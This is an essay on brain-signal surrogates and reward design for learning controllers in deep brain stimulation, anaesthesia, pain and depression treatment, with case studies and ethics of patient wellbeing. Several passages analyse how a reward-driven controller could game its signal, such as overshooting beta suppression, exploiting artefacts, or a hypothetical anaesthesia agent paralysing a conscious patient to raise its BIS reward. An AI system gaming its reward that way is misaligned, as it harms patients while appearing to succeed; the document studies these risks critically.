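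The company's larger HOPE trial was a stronger test. It randomly assigned 673 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease to daily sessions at home with Spectris or a sham device. Cognito announced later in 2026 that the two groups did not differ after 12 months on the primary endpoint, a combined score for thinking and daily function. The secondary endpoints showed no significant differences either.

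Among the 395 patients with mild disease, decline was 56 per cent slower on a scale of daily function and 47 per cent slower on a scale of thinking and function. The investigators had planned this subgroup analysis in advance, but they did not correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. On the trial's primary measure, the difference in the mild subgroup had a p-value of 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The mild subgroup made up more than half of the patients, yet its benefit disappears across the whole trial. This implies that patients with moderate disease gained less, and they may even have done worse with the real device. BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026) reports that the company plans to discuss a path to authorisation with the FDA despite the missed endpoint.

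Cognito had planned to use EEG in HOPE as supporting evidence about how the treatment works. The clinical scores alone cannot show whether patients' brain rhythms responded.

### Why a trial finds no benefit

A trial of a treatment aimed at a signal may show no benefit because the treatment didn't change the signal, because changing the signal doesn't improve patients' health, or because the trial was too small to detect a real benefit. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the signal in both the treatment and control groups and estimate how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

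The sleep experiments did change the signal, so the failure to detect an effect on memory means either that the signal is unimportant for memory or that the trial was too small. A comparison of 19 people, each tested under both conditions, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Henin and colleagues' results therefore count against a large effect on memory, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

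A small sample is less likely to explain the ADHD result. With 142 children in the analysis, the margin of error is, by a rough calculation, about a third of a standard deviation either way. The benefit at the end of treatment was therefore probably small at best, and either the feedback didn't lower the ratio enough or a lower ratio doesn't improve attention. If the ratio hardly changed, researchers could improve the training, but if it fell and attention stayed the same, they would need a different target.

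HOPE was larger still, so poor statistical power cannot easily explain the lack of an average effect across all its patients. The treatment could still help only patients with mild disease. Testing that properly would take a new trial with only those patients and an outcome chosen in advance.

Soula and colleagues' result mainly supports the explanation that flicker didn't change the intended signal, native gamma rhythms. If so, the unchanged amyloid is little evidence for or against the idea that stronger gamma rhythms would help, because the experiment didn't test it.

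### Another treatment, or a stronger optimiser

Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when a trial compares drugs that lower blood pressure, but would be unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He thought evidence for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments, but was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general because the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome has to be exactly the same under every treatment.

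A trial showing that beta activity tracks the benefit of levodopa would not validate beta activity as a measure of benefit from deep brain stimulation (DBS), because electrical current can affect the patient's health in ways that a drug doesn't.

Statisticians can handle some changes of setting. Liu and colleagues adjust for differences in the mix of patients between an old trial and a new population, assuming that similar patients would respond the same way in both. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) takes the relationship between surrogate and outcome from an earlier study, allows for a range of departures from it, and calculates the probability that the treatment in a new study does harm on average. The result depends on which departures the researchers consider plausible, and a treatment that acts in an entirely new way may cause one outside that range.

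A learning controller creates this problem even if the patients and the hardware stay the same. Suppose researchers tested the invented stimulator at 1 and 2 units of current and symptoms improved at both settings. The reading might then seem a reasonable surrogate. But an agent rewarded for lowering the reading would raise the current beyond the tested settings to 6 units, where the reading reaches 0 and the symptom score is 46, far worse than with no treatment.

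A clinician could prevent this by capping the current at 2, and the agent would then settle at a score of 26. But a real controller may also set the timing, frequency and shape of its pulses. If only the current were capped, it could combine these in ways no trial had tested, and some combinations that lower the reading may harm the patient.

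## Learning controllers and what their reward functions ask for

The reward function affects how far a learning controller will push a brain signal. A reward for lowering the reading keeps increasing as the reading falls, whereas a reward for reaching a target stops increasing once the reading gets there. Researchers have tried both kinds in DBS and anaesthesia, mostly in simulation.

### Training a chimpanzee out of a brain rhythm

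In an early experiment with the first kind, the learner was the brain of a chimpanzee called Paddy. The physiologist José Delgado describes the experiment, which his team completed in June 1969, in *Physical Control of the Mind*. Paddy had electrodes implanted in her brain and moved freely in her cage. A radio unit sent recordings from her left and right amygdala, two small structures deep in the brain, to a computer in the next room. Both normally produced spindles (bursts of waves lasting about a second) several times a minute. Whenever the computer detected a spindle, it stimulated a point in Paddy's reticular formation, part of the brainstem, where animals find stimulation unpleasant.

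After about two hours, spindles had fallen to half their usual rate. Six days later, with two hours of feedback a day, they had fallen to 1 per cent. Paddy had become quieter, less attentive and less motivated in behavioural tests, though she still made no errors on smell and vision tasks. Two weeks after the team disconnected the computer, her recordings and behaviour were back to normal. Delgado reports similar results from several repetitions. By his account, the team only recorded from the amygdala, though Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control* says the unpleasant stimulation was delivered there.

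Paddy's brain learned while the computer followed a fixed rule. In effect, each spindle scored −1, so the best possible score was zero spindles. But spindles were part of her normal brain activity, and the rule did not include her behavior. A tester who counted only errors would have found nothing wrong with her.

The experiment doesn't establish that losing the spindles made her subdued, because repeated punishment could have done that by itself. Delgado mentions no comparison in which the computer gave the same stimulation at times unrelated to the spindles. By the sixth day she had few spindles left to punish, so that day's stimulation can't explain much, but the after-effects of earlier sessions might.

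### A simulated agent that overshoots the healthy value

Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained a DBS agent on a computer model of the brain circuit that Parkinson's disease disrupts. The model has ten neurons in each region and can run in a healthy or a Parkinsonian state.

Every tenth of a second, the agent receives six numbers. Four describe the size and shape of what we can call the conductance signal, which reflects how strongly signals pass through synapses in the internal globus pallidus, the circuit's main output. The fifth is beta power in the same region, and the sixth measures how irregular the activity in the subthalamic nucleus is. The agent then chooses a stimulation frequency, from 0 to 185 pulses a second, and an amplitude, from 0 to 5,000 microamps per square centimetre. Its reward is

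r = −0.68 r₁ − 0.32 r₂

Here r₁ is the power of the conductance signal between 1 and 20 Hz, and r₂ represents energy use:

r₂ = 0.85 × (frequency ÷ 185) + 0.15 × (amplitude ÷ 5,000)

Carter and colleagues put most of the weight on frequency because repeated high-frequency stimulation can cause a weak voice, eye-movement problems and nausea.

They compared the trained agent with standard DBS at a fixed 130 pulses a second.

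| Condition | Power of conductance signal | Gap from healthy | Beta power | Gap from healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2,200 | 0 | 348,000 | 0 |
| Untreated Parkinson's | 3,140 | +940 | 896,000 | +548,000 |
| Standard DBS | 1,360 | −840 | 361,000 | +13,000 |
| Learning agent | 1,260 | −940 | 336,000 | −12,000 |

Standard DBS lowered the conductance signal well below its healthy value, and the agent lowered it a further 7.35 per cent, which Carter and colleagues count as a success. The signal ended 940 below the healthy value with the agent and is 940 above it in untreated disease, so a reward for closeness to healthy would score the two equally. A healthy brain would score worse than either treatment on r₁ alone.

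Beta power ended within 4 per cent of its healthy value, although the agent received it only as an input and was not rewarded for changing it. This is some evidence that the agent did more than lower the measure it was rewarded for, though both measures come from the same few simulated neurons.

Effective DBS also doesn't have to restore healthy activity. Standard DBS relieves symptoms in real patients, but a reward based on closeness to healthy activity would give it a score of −840, barely better than the −940 for no treatment. So the healthy value may be the wrong target for a brain under stimulation, or the model may represent this signal poorly. The figures show that the agent overshot, but we can't tell from them whether overshooting does harm, because the model doesn't simulate movement, speech or mood.

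Each training episode covered one second of simulated brain activity, so the agent also could not learn from side effects that take minutes to appear.

These limits matter because Carter and colleagues hope that an agent trained this way could keep learning inside a patient without a neurologist tuning it further. That would remove the person best placed to notice if the patient got worse while the reward improved.

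Carter and colleagues chose their signal with this use in mind. Earlier simulated agents mostly earned reward for reducing the "error index", which counts how often the thalamus fails to relay a pulse from the cortex. The index is arguably closer to what the circuit is for, but nobody can calculate it in a patient, because the pulses arriving from the cortex are unknown. Carter and colleagues instead use a conductance signal, which they propose to infer from the local field potential. That may be difficult too, since their method needs the timing of nerve impulses and the field potential does not isolate the firing of single neurons.

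### Where the reward stops rising

Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, use a threshold that looks like a target. At each step, their agent decides whether to deliver a pulse to a simulated brain. If P is recent average beta power, the reward is

−(10 × (P − 0.35))² when P is 0.35 or more

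+(10 × (P − 0.35))² when P is below 0.35

The reward is −1 when P is 0.45, 0 at the threshold of 0.35, 1 at 0.25, 4 at 0.15 and 9 at 0.05. Below the threshold, each further drop of 0.1 raises the reward by more than the one before, so the incentive to suppress beta activity is strongest when there is least of it left.

The reward formula has no penalty for pulses, so an extra pulse lowers the reward only if it leads to higher beta power. Ravivarapu and colleagues nevertheless write that this reward also discourages unnecessary stimulation.

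To speed up learning, a model is also trained to predict the reward for each action, and its prediction is added to the real reward. If the predictions are accurate, this doubles the reward without changing which action is best. But if the model overrates an action, the agent may learn to favour that action because of predicted reward it never receives.

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, use a threshold that does limit the reward. Their agent sets the current as a fraction, a, of the strength that clinicians chose for the patient's continuous DBS. Every two seconds it receives

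−0.3a when beta activity is below the threshold

−1 − 0.3a when beta activity is at or above the threshold

With beta activity below the threshold, full current scores −0.3 and half current scores −0.15. Zero current with beta activity above the threshold scores −1. Using current to get beta activity below the threshold therefore always improves the score, but lowering beta activity further adds nothing. The agent does best with the weakest current that keeps it below the threshold.

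If we applied this kind of reward to Carter and colleagues' simulation, with the threshold just above 2,200, standard DBS and the learning agent would score equally on the conductance signal. Their rewards would differ only in the penalty for stimulation. We would not have to decide whether overshooting is harmful, but only that penalty would discourage it.

The shape of the reward also affects how much an agent can gain from an artefact. With a "lower is better" reward, any false drop in the reading increases the reward, and a bigger drop increases it more. A "low enough" reward limits the gain to the reward for crossing the threshold. With a target range, the agent would lose reward if the artefact pushed the reading below the range, so it would do best with an artefact that put the reading within the range.

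A measure added to a reward may not have the influence its designers expect. Carter and colleagues' agent used 31 per cent less power than standard DBS, and they credit the reward with managing power efficiently. But at average settings, r₂ is 0.672 for standard DBS (130 pulses a second at an amplitude of 2,500) and 0.671 for the agent (135 pulses a second at 1,690). Because r₂ gives frequency so much weight, the agent's slightly higher frequency cancelled out a cut in amplitude of about a third, so the agent earned almost no extra reward for saving energy.

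### Learned controllers in four patients

Gao and colleagues tested their controllers at Duke University on four people with Parkinson's disease. The patients had Summit RC+S research implants, the same model that earlier researchers had seen trigger itself. The controller ran on a tablet, read the last 20 seconds of beta activity, and sent a new current setting to the implant every two seconds.

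Learning by trial and error usually takes far more attempts than a patient could sit through, so the agents learned from recordings. At first, a simple controller chose currents at random, above a minimum set for the patient's safety and comfort. Between monthly visits, the team trained agents on the recordings collected from that patient so far. They tested two to four agents at the next visit, with a session of continuous DBS between agents.

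Near the end of each session, the patient opened and closed one hand as fast as possible for ten seconds and rated the treatment from 1 to 10. A smartwatch measured how much of the session the patient spent with at least mild tremor.

None of these clinical measures entered the reward used for training. Gao and colleagues explain that one value per session is too sparse to guide a decision made every two seconds. But they did use the measures to choose which agents to test. A separate model, built from the recordings, predicted each candidate's total training reward plus

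C₂ × grasp speed + C₃ × patient rating − C₄ × tremor

where the C's are positive weights. The team could then give priority to the candidates with the best predictions. They also added recordings from the learned controllers to the training data only after those controllers had clearly outperformed the random one, on measures that included the clinical ones.

This made the team less likely to pick an agent that lowered beta activity but left the patient slow. It also meant the clinical measures were not an independent check on the agents, because the team had selected the agents partly for doing well on them. The weights determined how much improvement in one symptom could offset worsening in another, so with a heavy enough weight on grasp speed, a controller that made tremor worse could still rank first.

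The learned controllers used 20 to 55 per cent less stimulation energy than continuous DBS. Most comparisons of beta activity, grasp speed, ratings and tremor found no statistically significant difference between the two, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers worked about as well. There may have been too little data to establish this, since the sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes and the learned controllers ran for about 15 hours in total across all four patients. But the same tests usually detected a difference when the team switched stimulation off, so they would probably have detected a large loss of benefit.

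The agents had little opportunity to do harm because they could not exceed the patient's usual current, they did not learn during a session, and clinical experts supervised every trial. Sudden changes in current also add false beta power to these implants' recordings. This known artefact would probably have reduced the agents' reward, so they would have tended to learn smoother control. An artefact that lowered the beta reading would be more worrying, because an agent would learn to produce it.

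### Keeping an anaesthetised patient near a target

Anaesthesia is a more natural fit for a target. With too little anaesthetic, a patient may wake during surgery, while too much can destabilise the body or impair thinking afterwards. *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits Moore and colleagues with the first use of reinforcement learning to control anaesthesia. In 2014, Moore's team published a study in human volunteers in which an agent controlled propofol, a common anaesthetic, to keep the bispectral index (BIS) near a target.

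Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown (2020), in *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on simulated patients of varying age, height, weight and sensitivity to propofol. Every five seconds, the agent gives either 8.35 milligrams of the drug or none. The score for each case is minus the total gap between the patient's level of unconsciousness and the target. After each batch of 16 cases, the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat its choices from the best-scoring 30 per cent. In tests, the agent's typical error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a conventional controller.

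The agent receives a noisy reading of the patient's level of unconsciousness, but the simulator computes the reward from the true level. A false reading therefore can't increase the agent's reward. This protection would still hold in a hospital if the agent stopped learning before it was used on patients. If it kept learning there, its reward would have to be computed from the reading, because nobody can observe the true level.

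Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*, train two agents together. One controls propofol and the other controls remifentanil, a painkiller. They choose doses every 30 seconds and earn

reward = exp(−(BIS − 50)² ÷ 800)

The reward is 1 when BIS is 50, about 0.88 at 40 or 60, and about 0.32 at 20 or 80. It penalises an overdose that pushes BIS too low, which a "lower is better" reward would not do.

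Li and colleagues chose BIS for the reward because three machine learning models ranked it as the most important of the recorded indicators. A high ranking means that BIS is useful for prediction, but not that it captures everything anaesthesia is meant to achieve. They note that BIS can miss whether a patient will stay still and how the body responds automatically. Blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature are among the agents' inputs, but they don't affect the reward. Although one of the drugs is a painkiller, the reward contains no measure of pain. The two main scores for the finished system are its total reward and its typical distance from a BIS of 50. If the system beats anaesthetists' recorded doses on those scores, it is better at holding BIS near 50, which was only one of the anaesthetists' aims.

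Cai and colleagues use no brain signals. Their agent learns propofol dosing from records of real operations and receives a reward of 1 when blood pressure is within 15 per cent of a target, 0.5 when it is within 30 per cent, and −1 otherwise. The agent would receive full reward for a patient who was awake but had steady blood pressure. Because the target is the patient's own average over the operation, it would also receive full reward for steady pressure at any level, even a dangerously low one.

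They also subtract a penalty for the dose:

(distance from target ÷ target) × dose

The penalty was meant to discourage high doses only when blood pressure was already near the target. But it is zero at the target and grows as blood pressure moves away, which is the reverse of what the paper describes. Another rule limits the damage by keeping the agent's doses close to those anaesthetists gave in similar situations.

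### If the agent could also give a muscle relaxant

None of these studies shows deliberate tampering, and most gave the agents little opportunity for it. Carter, Ravivarapu, Schamberg and their colleagues trained and tested their agents entirely in simulation. Cai and colleagues used records of past operations, and Li and colleagues used both records and a simulator built from them. Only Gao's and Moore's teams tested controllers on people. The two simulations of DBS calculate the signal from model neurons, with no electrode or amplifier to introduce an artefact. An agent can't exploit a fault that the simulator leaves out, so good behaviour in simulation is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a patient.

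The reward in Li and colleagues' system depends entirely on BIS. Suppose the system had a third agent that could give a muscle relaxant, and the reward stayed the same. We can estimate the relaxant's effect from the BIS readings of volunteers who were paralysed while awake.

| Patient | BIS | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, no drugs (assumed value) | 97 | 0.06 |
| Awake and paralysed, median with rocuronium | 73 | 0.52 |
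| Awake and paralysed, median with suxamethonium | 66 | 0.73 |
| Awake and paralysed, lowest reading | 44 | 0.96 |
| Anaesthetised, exactly on target | 50 | 1.00 |

A system that paralysed a conscious patient could therefore receive between half and nearly all of the maximum reward. Proper anaesthesia would still yield at least slightly more, so the reward would not favour paralysis alone if the system could reliably reach 50 with propofol.

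A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. Suppose a lightly anaesthetised patient has a BIS of 65, and 15 points of it come from the forehead muscles. (This is a simplification, since BIS is not really a simple sum.) The reward is 0.75. Either more propofol or the relaxant could lower the reading to 50 and raise the reward to 1, but only the propofol would make the patient more deeply unconscious. Since the agents receive a reward every 30 seconds, they would do best with whichever drug worked faster.

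The target can also make a false reading more dangerous. Suppose another patient has a BIS of 55, again with 15 points from muscle, and the relaxant brings the reading down to 40. The reward is then 0.88, and the agents can raise it to 1 by giving less propofol until the reading returns to 50. The patient is now paralysed and closer to waking. A "lower is better" reward would avoid this but would encourage an overdose.

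The same thing could happen if a human anaesthetist gave the relaxant and the agents controlled only the other two drugs, but that would be a control error rather than tampering.

A system trained on existing records might never discover this. Some studies have found that relaxants barely change BIS in patients who are already well anaesthetised, and anaesthetists don't paralyse conscious patients to test the monitor. A simulator built from records of ordinary operations would therefore be based on few examples of the effect. A system that kept experimenting on real patients would be more likely to find it, especially in lightly anaesthetised patients.

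## Mood, pain and pleasure, where feeling better is part of the goal

Treatment is harder to distinguish from reward tampering in pain and depression because part of the goal is to change an experience. A stimulator that changes the neural activity the experience depends on may have achieved that part of the goal directly. In anaesthesia and movement disorders, the signal and the goal are clearly different, so a doctor can check one against the other. For example, a muscle relaxant can lower the bispectral index without anaesthetising the patient, and a stimulator can lower beta activity without helping the patient move.

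The argument has three steps:

1. One aim of treating pain is that the patient stops hurting.
2. Hurting depends on some state of the nervous system, and stops when that state stops.
3. A device that ends the state has therefore achieved the aim, even if nothing else about the patient has changed.

In Parkinson's disease, ending a harmful rhythm is worthwhile only if movement improves afterwards. In pain, no further step is needed.

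This argument applies to the neural state, though, not to a recording of it, which could change while the patient hurts as much as before. Feeling better is also only part of the goal. A person with depression may be unable to work or look after a family, and doctors diagnose the condition from low mood or loss of pleasure that lasts for weeks, so an hour of good mood is not a recovery.

Researchers have used very different signals in these conditions, and none of the devices described below learns from a reward.

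### A spinal signal that measures dose

Spinal cord stimulation treats chronic pain with electrodes placed next to the spinal cord. The distance between the electrodes and the cord changes as the patient moves. *Closed-loop SCS and sensing*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a patient arching their back, which brings the cord closer to the electrodes, so the same current activates more tissue.

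The Evoke system, made by Saluda Medical, corrects for this by recording the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), the combined response of the nerve fibres that fire after each pulse. Mekhail, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *ECAP-controlled closed-loop versus open-loop SCS for the treatment of chronic pain*, describe a controller that works from

error = target ECAP − measured ECAP

It adjusts the current based on how large the error is, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. It raises the current when the response is too small and lowers it when the response is too large.

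The ECAP therefore measures dose. An on-target reading means the pulse activated the intended amount of nerve tissue, but the patient may still be in pain.

*Long-term safety and efficacy of closed-loop spinal cord stimulation* (2020) reports a trial of 134 people whose back and leg pain had not responded to other treatment. Everyone had the same device, with the feedback loop on in one group and off in the other, and neither patients nor staff knew who was in which group. Treatment counted as successful if pain fell by at least half without an increase in pain medication. After three months, it had succeeded for 51 of 62 patients with the loop on (82 per cent) and 38 of 63 with it off (60 per cent). The gap was still 22 percentage points after a year. At three years, Mekhail and colleagues found that pain had fallen by at least half for 78 per cent of patients with the loop on and 49 per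 cent with it off, though they generally used the last known score for patients who had left the study.

The feedback loop kept the response about three times closer to its target. But the typical response was also twice as large with the loop on, so the extra relief could have come from a steadier dose or a bigger one. Because both groups received stimulation, the trial cannot show how much of either group's relief came from the current rather than from expecting to get better. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, from the body that advises the health service in England, notes that the company funded the research and that no study had compared Evoke with a stimulator in routine NHS use.

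A dose signal shows a false improvement when the reading is on target but the patient hurts as much as before. At three months, 11 of the 62 patients with the loop on had not met the trial's standard for success. A learning controller rewarded for keeping the ECAP on target could have earned nearly full reward in all 11. An electrical artefact that resembled an ECAP would cause a different problem, making the device reduce the current while too few nerve fibres were responding.

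Even real pain relief may leave much of the illness in place. Mekhail and colleagues also looked at pain, physical disability, mood, sleep and quality of life together, and counted the patients who had improved meaningfully in all of these areas that were impaired at the start. At three years, 45 per cent of the patients with the loop on had done so, far fewer than had halved their pain.

### A brain signal that follows recovery from depression

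Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, looked for a brain signal of depression itself. They treated ten people with severe depression by stimulating the subcallosal cingulate, a deep frontal brain region linked to sadness. After 24 weeks, nine had improved by more than half on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression, and seven were in remission. The study had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the stimulation caused.

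The team had usable recordings from six patients, five of whom recovered in the typical way. They labelled those five patients' first four weeks of treatment "sick" and their last four "stable response", then trained a neural network to distinguish the two from recordings made with the stimulation off. When they tested it on each patient after training on the other four, it scored 0.87 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second network condensed the difference into a single number, whose week-by-week agreement with the Hamilton scale was 0.94 on the same measure.

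All the "sick" recordings came early and all the "stable response" recordings came late, so the network might have learned to recognise how long a patient had been receiving stimulation instead of how well they were. The sixth patient's recordings are evidence against this. That patient began treatment almost free of symptoms and later relapsed, and the signal moved from well to sick, the opposite of the change expected from time alone. It crossed the threshold for relapse in week 12, five weeks before the Hamilton score did. But the researchers analysed this afterwards and in only one patient, so they could not say how often the signal would raise a false alarm.

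Another patient's signal indicated recovery well before the Hamilton score did. On the scale's separate items, the team found that anxiety had risen while the core symptoms of depression had not changed, which was consistent with the psychiatrist's notes. Alagapan and colleagues conclude that the signal could help doctors tell a relapse from passing distress. If so, it measures the illness more than how the patient feels, since an anxious patient still feels bad.

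The course of recovery also makes a simple reward risky. In all five typical patients, the slower part of the beta band on the left side of the brain fell below its pre-treatment level in the first month and had risen above it by the last. A controller rewarded only for raising beta activity, or only for lowering it, would have been wrong for part of the treatment. Patients' feelings also change unevenly. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a rapid easing of negative mood when stimulation begins, followed by slower improvement over weeks to months. Crowell, Garlow and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, found that patients' self-ratings predictably get worse for a time before they stabilise. A controller that followed daily ratings might stop a treatment that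 was working.

A false improvement here would be a signal that moves towards "well" while the patient stays depressed. Something like this may have happened when psychiatrists raised the voltage. In the week after eight of these increases, the signal moved towards recovery, but the Hamilton score did not change consistently. The signal may have responded sooner than the symptoms, or the current may have shifted the signal without helping the patient. Eight increases are too few to tell which. In either case, a learning controller rewarded on this signal would be rewarded for raising the voltage.

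Alagapan and colleagues also analysed patients' faces in videos of their weekly interviews, and the changes broadly matched the brain signal. This is useful supporting evidence, but stimulation can act on the face more directly. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient in whom stimulating the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, produced smiling and euphoria. Alagapan and colleagues note that one of the pathways they stimulated affects the nerves of the upper face, so the current's effect on those nerves could partly explain a more cheerful expression.

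### A signal that triggers treatment in one patient

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, looked for a brain signal of how one patient felt at a given moment. The patient was a 36-year-old woman with severe depression since childhood. For ten days, the team recorded from ten temporary electrodes while she rated her symptoms. Fast gamma activity in the amygdala was higher when she felt worse and distinguished her worse periods from her better ones with 77 per cent accuracy. Stimulating a different site, around the ventral striatum, relieved her symptoms.

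The team then implanted a device that detected the gamma activity and responded with six seconds of stimulation. Her score on a 54-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. The researchers call the speed of the initial drop highly unusual for depression that has resisted treatment. But she was a single patient, and the clinicians sometimes knew when she was receiving stimulation.

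The result also doesn't show whether timing the stimulation to the signal helped. The device detected the activity 468 times on an average day, but the team capped stimulation at 300 bursts, or half an hour in total, to protect her sleep. She would therefore reach the cap on an average day and receive about the same amount of stimulation on days with more detections. To test the timing, researchers would have to compare this treatment with the same half-hour of stimulation given at times unrelated to the signal.

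Of the signals described here, this one comes closest to measuring feeling, though it tracked her anxiety as well as her depression. Stimulation could improve the signal by quieting the amygdala without relieving her distress. Her ratings could also be misleading if she enjoyed the sensation of stimulation and this influenced her answers. Scangos and colleagues reduced that risk by using a current too weak for her to feel.

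Delgado's chimpanzee learned to produce fewer spindles when each one triggered unpleasant stimulation. If a patient can feel the stimulation and finds it pleasant, the patient's brain might similarly learn to produce more of the activity that triggers it, even if that activity is a sign of illness. Nothing suggests that this happened to Scangos and colleagues' patient.

### When pleasure and treatment came apart

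In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a middle-aged American woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, summarises the case. The woman could turn on and adjust the stimulation herself, and it produced erotic feelings. She used it near full power, sometimes for whole days. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene, developed an irregular heartbeat several times and wore an open sore into the finger she used on the controls.

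Frank writes that the stimulation felt so good that the woman ignored all her other discomforts. Judged by a pain score alone, the stimulation might therefore have seemed a success. That score could also have been accurate, and if so, the case would resemble gaming more than tampering.

The same extract describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published a discussion of the case in 2012. Once the man's battery was due for replacement, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

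| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man asked to be a little happier for the coming weeks, and Synofzik refused. A controller rewarded for high happiness and low anxiety would have chosen 4 volts, even if the man felt exactly as happy as he reported. The doctor disputed whether that much happiness should be the goal.

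The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys faced a similar request from a young woman with OCD. Her compulsions had not improved, but she felt happy for the first time in a long while and asked him to leave the settings alone. He switched the stimulation off because he saw his job as treating her complaints, not making her happy.

In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation greatly improved his movement but made him manic, and he ran into serious debt. Without it he could think clearly, but was so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors could not find a setting that avoided both problems. They switched the stimulation off and asked him to decide, and he chose to have it on, although this meant being committed to a psychiatric hospital.

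### Who decides what counts as better

The doctors and patients in these cases used different standards to judge whether a change was legitimate. These included whether the treatment relieves a diagnosed disorder, what the patient wants now, what the patient wants when not stimulated, and how well the patient's life goes over time.

| Patient | Relief of the disorder | Present wish | Wish when not stimulated | Functioning over time |
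|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the pain stimulator | Only as much as her pain needs | Continue | Unknown | Restrict it |
| Man who wanted to be happier | Stay at 3 volts | Increase | Unknown | Depends on the effects of a higher setting |
| Woman with OCD who felt happy | Change the settings | Continue | Unknown | Continue only if her life improves |
| Man with Parkinson's and mania | Unclear, since one disorder replaces another | Probably continue | Continue | Unclear, since either choice severely limits his life |

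Denys used relief of a diagnosed disorder as the standard. Unlike the patient's pleasure, it gives a doctor a reason to stop increasing the current. Synofzik and his colleagues similarly wrote that patients do not decide how to set a heart pacemaker. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the man knew best how 4 volts felt, but he had felt it only during a brief test, so he had no special knowledge of what weeks at that setting would do to him.

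This standard also depends on what depression is, and experts disagree about that. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression and is one of Alagapan's co-authors, regards it as an active mental pain. She told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist, regards the inability to feel pleasure as the central symptom. If he is right, a stimulator that restores pleasure treats the core of the illness, but on Mayberg's view it could add pleasure and leave the illness in place. She also warns that patients stimulated in the reward system will demand more and more current. Schlaepfer replies that he has never seen hypomania, a milder form of mania, in the patients he stimulates there, and that too much current at worst makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

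Some definitions of health can include happiness. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals. If being happy is one of those goals, Denys's patient may have become healthier even though her compulsions remained. Defenders of a narrower definition can fairly reply that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, but that doesn't settle a case like hers, which is close to the boundary.

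**The patient's present wish** is an appealing standard when the goal is an experience that nobody else can feel, but if it were the only standard, nobody could have objected while the woman with the pain stimulator kept pressing the button. A defender could say that her wish was compulsive and so not really her own, but would then need another standard to decide which wishes count. Respect for a patient's choices is also a stronger reason to honor a refusal than to meet a demand. A doctor who keeps stimulating someone who wants it to stop does a more serious wrong than one who declines a patient's request to raise the voltage.

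**The patient's wish when not stimulated** is useful because the current isn't influencing the patient's judgement at that moment. While manic, the man in the Dutch case might have approved of almost anything that kept the stimulation on. His decision carried more weight because he made it when he could think clearly and knew what he would lose by it.

Relying on the patient's unstimulated judgement works less well for depression, because the illness can distort that judgement. A patient who is convinced that nothing will help may refuse a treatment they would later be grateful for. Philosophers disagree about which judgement should prevail. Reinhard Merkel and colleagues argued in 2007 that a change of personality is authentic only if the patient approved of it beforehand. David DeGrazia gives authority to the changed person, if they understand how the change came about and identify with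 the result. His view allows for patients who could not have imagined being well, but it also relies on a judgement that the stimulation may have produced.

**Functioning over time** is closest to the view of Synofzik and his colleagues. They see no convincing objection in principle to using DBS to raise mood, but argue that the same effect can be healthy at one setting and harmful at another. Doctors therefore have to look at how it affects each area of a person's life. By this standard, the self-stimulation was plainly harmful. Whether a modest increase would harm the German man is an open question that a careful trial could help answer.

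One objection to judging treatment by functioning is that it leaves out how the patient feels, which is what made these cases different. A patient who returns to work but remains miserable has not recovered. Another objection is that this standard is paternalistic. If every treatment for a person's compulsions has failed, it seems harsh to take away their contentment because it has an artificial cause.

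The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to care about what causes a good feeling. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to spend their lives on it because they want to do things, not merely feel as if they had. L. W. Sumner's account of well-being requires people to be satisfied with their lives, but also to be informed about their real circumstances and to judge by their own values. Denys's patient could meet this test if she knew that her compulsions were unchanged and still judged her life better with the stimulation, and Denys would then have had a weaker case for switching it off.

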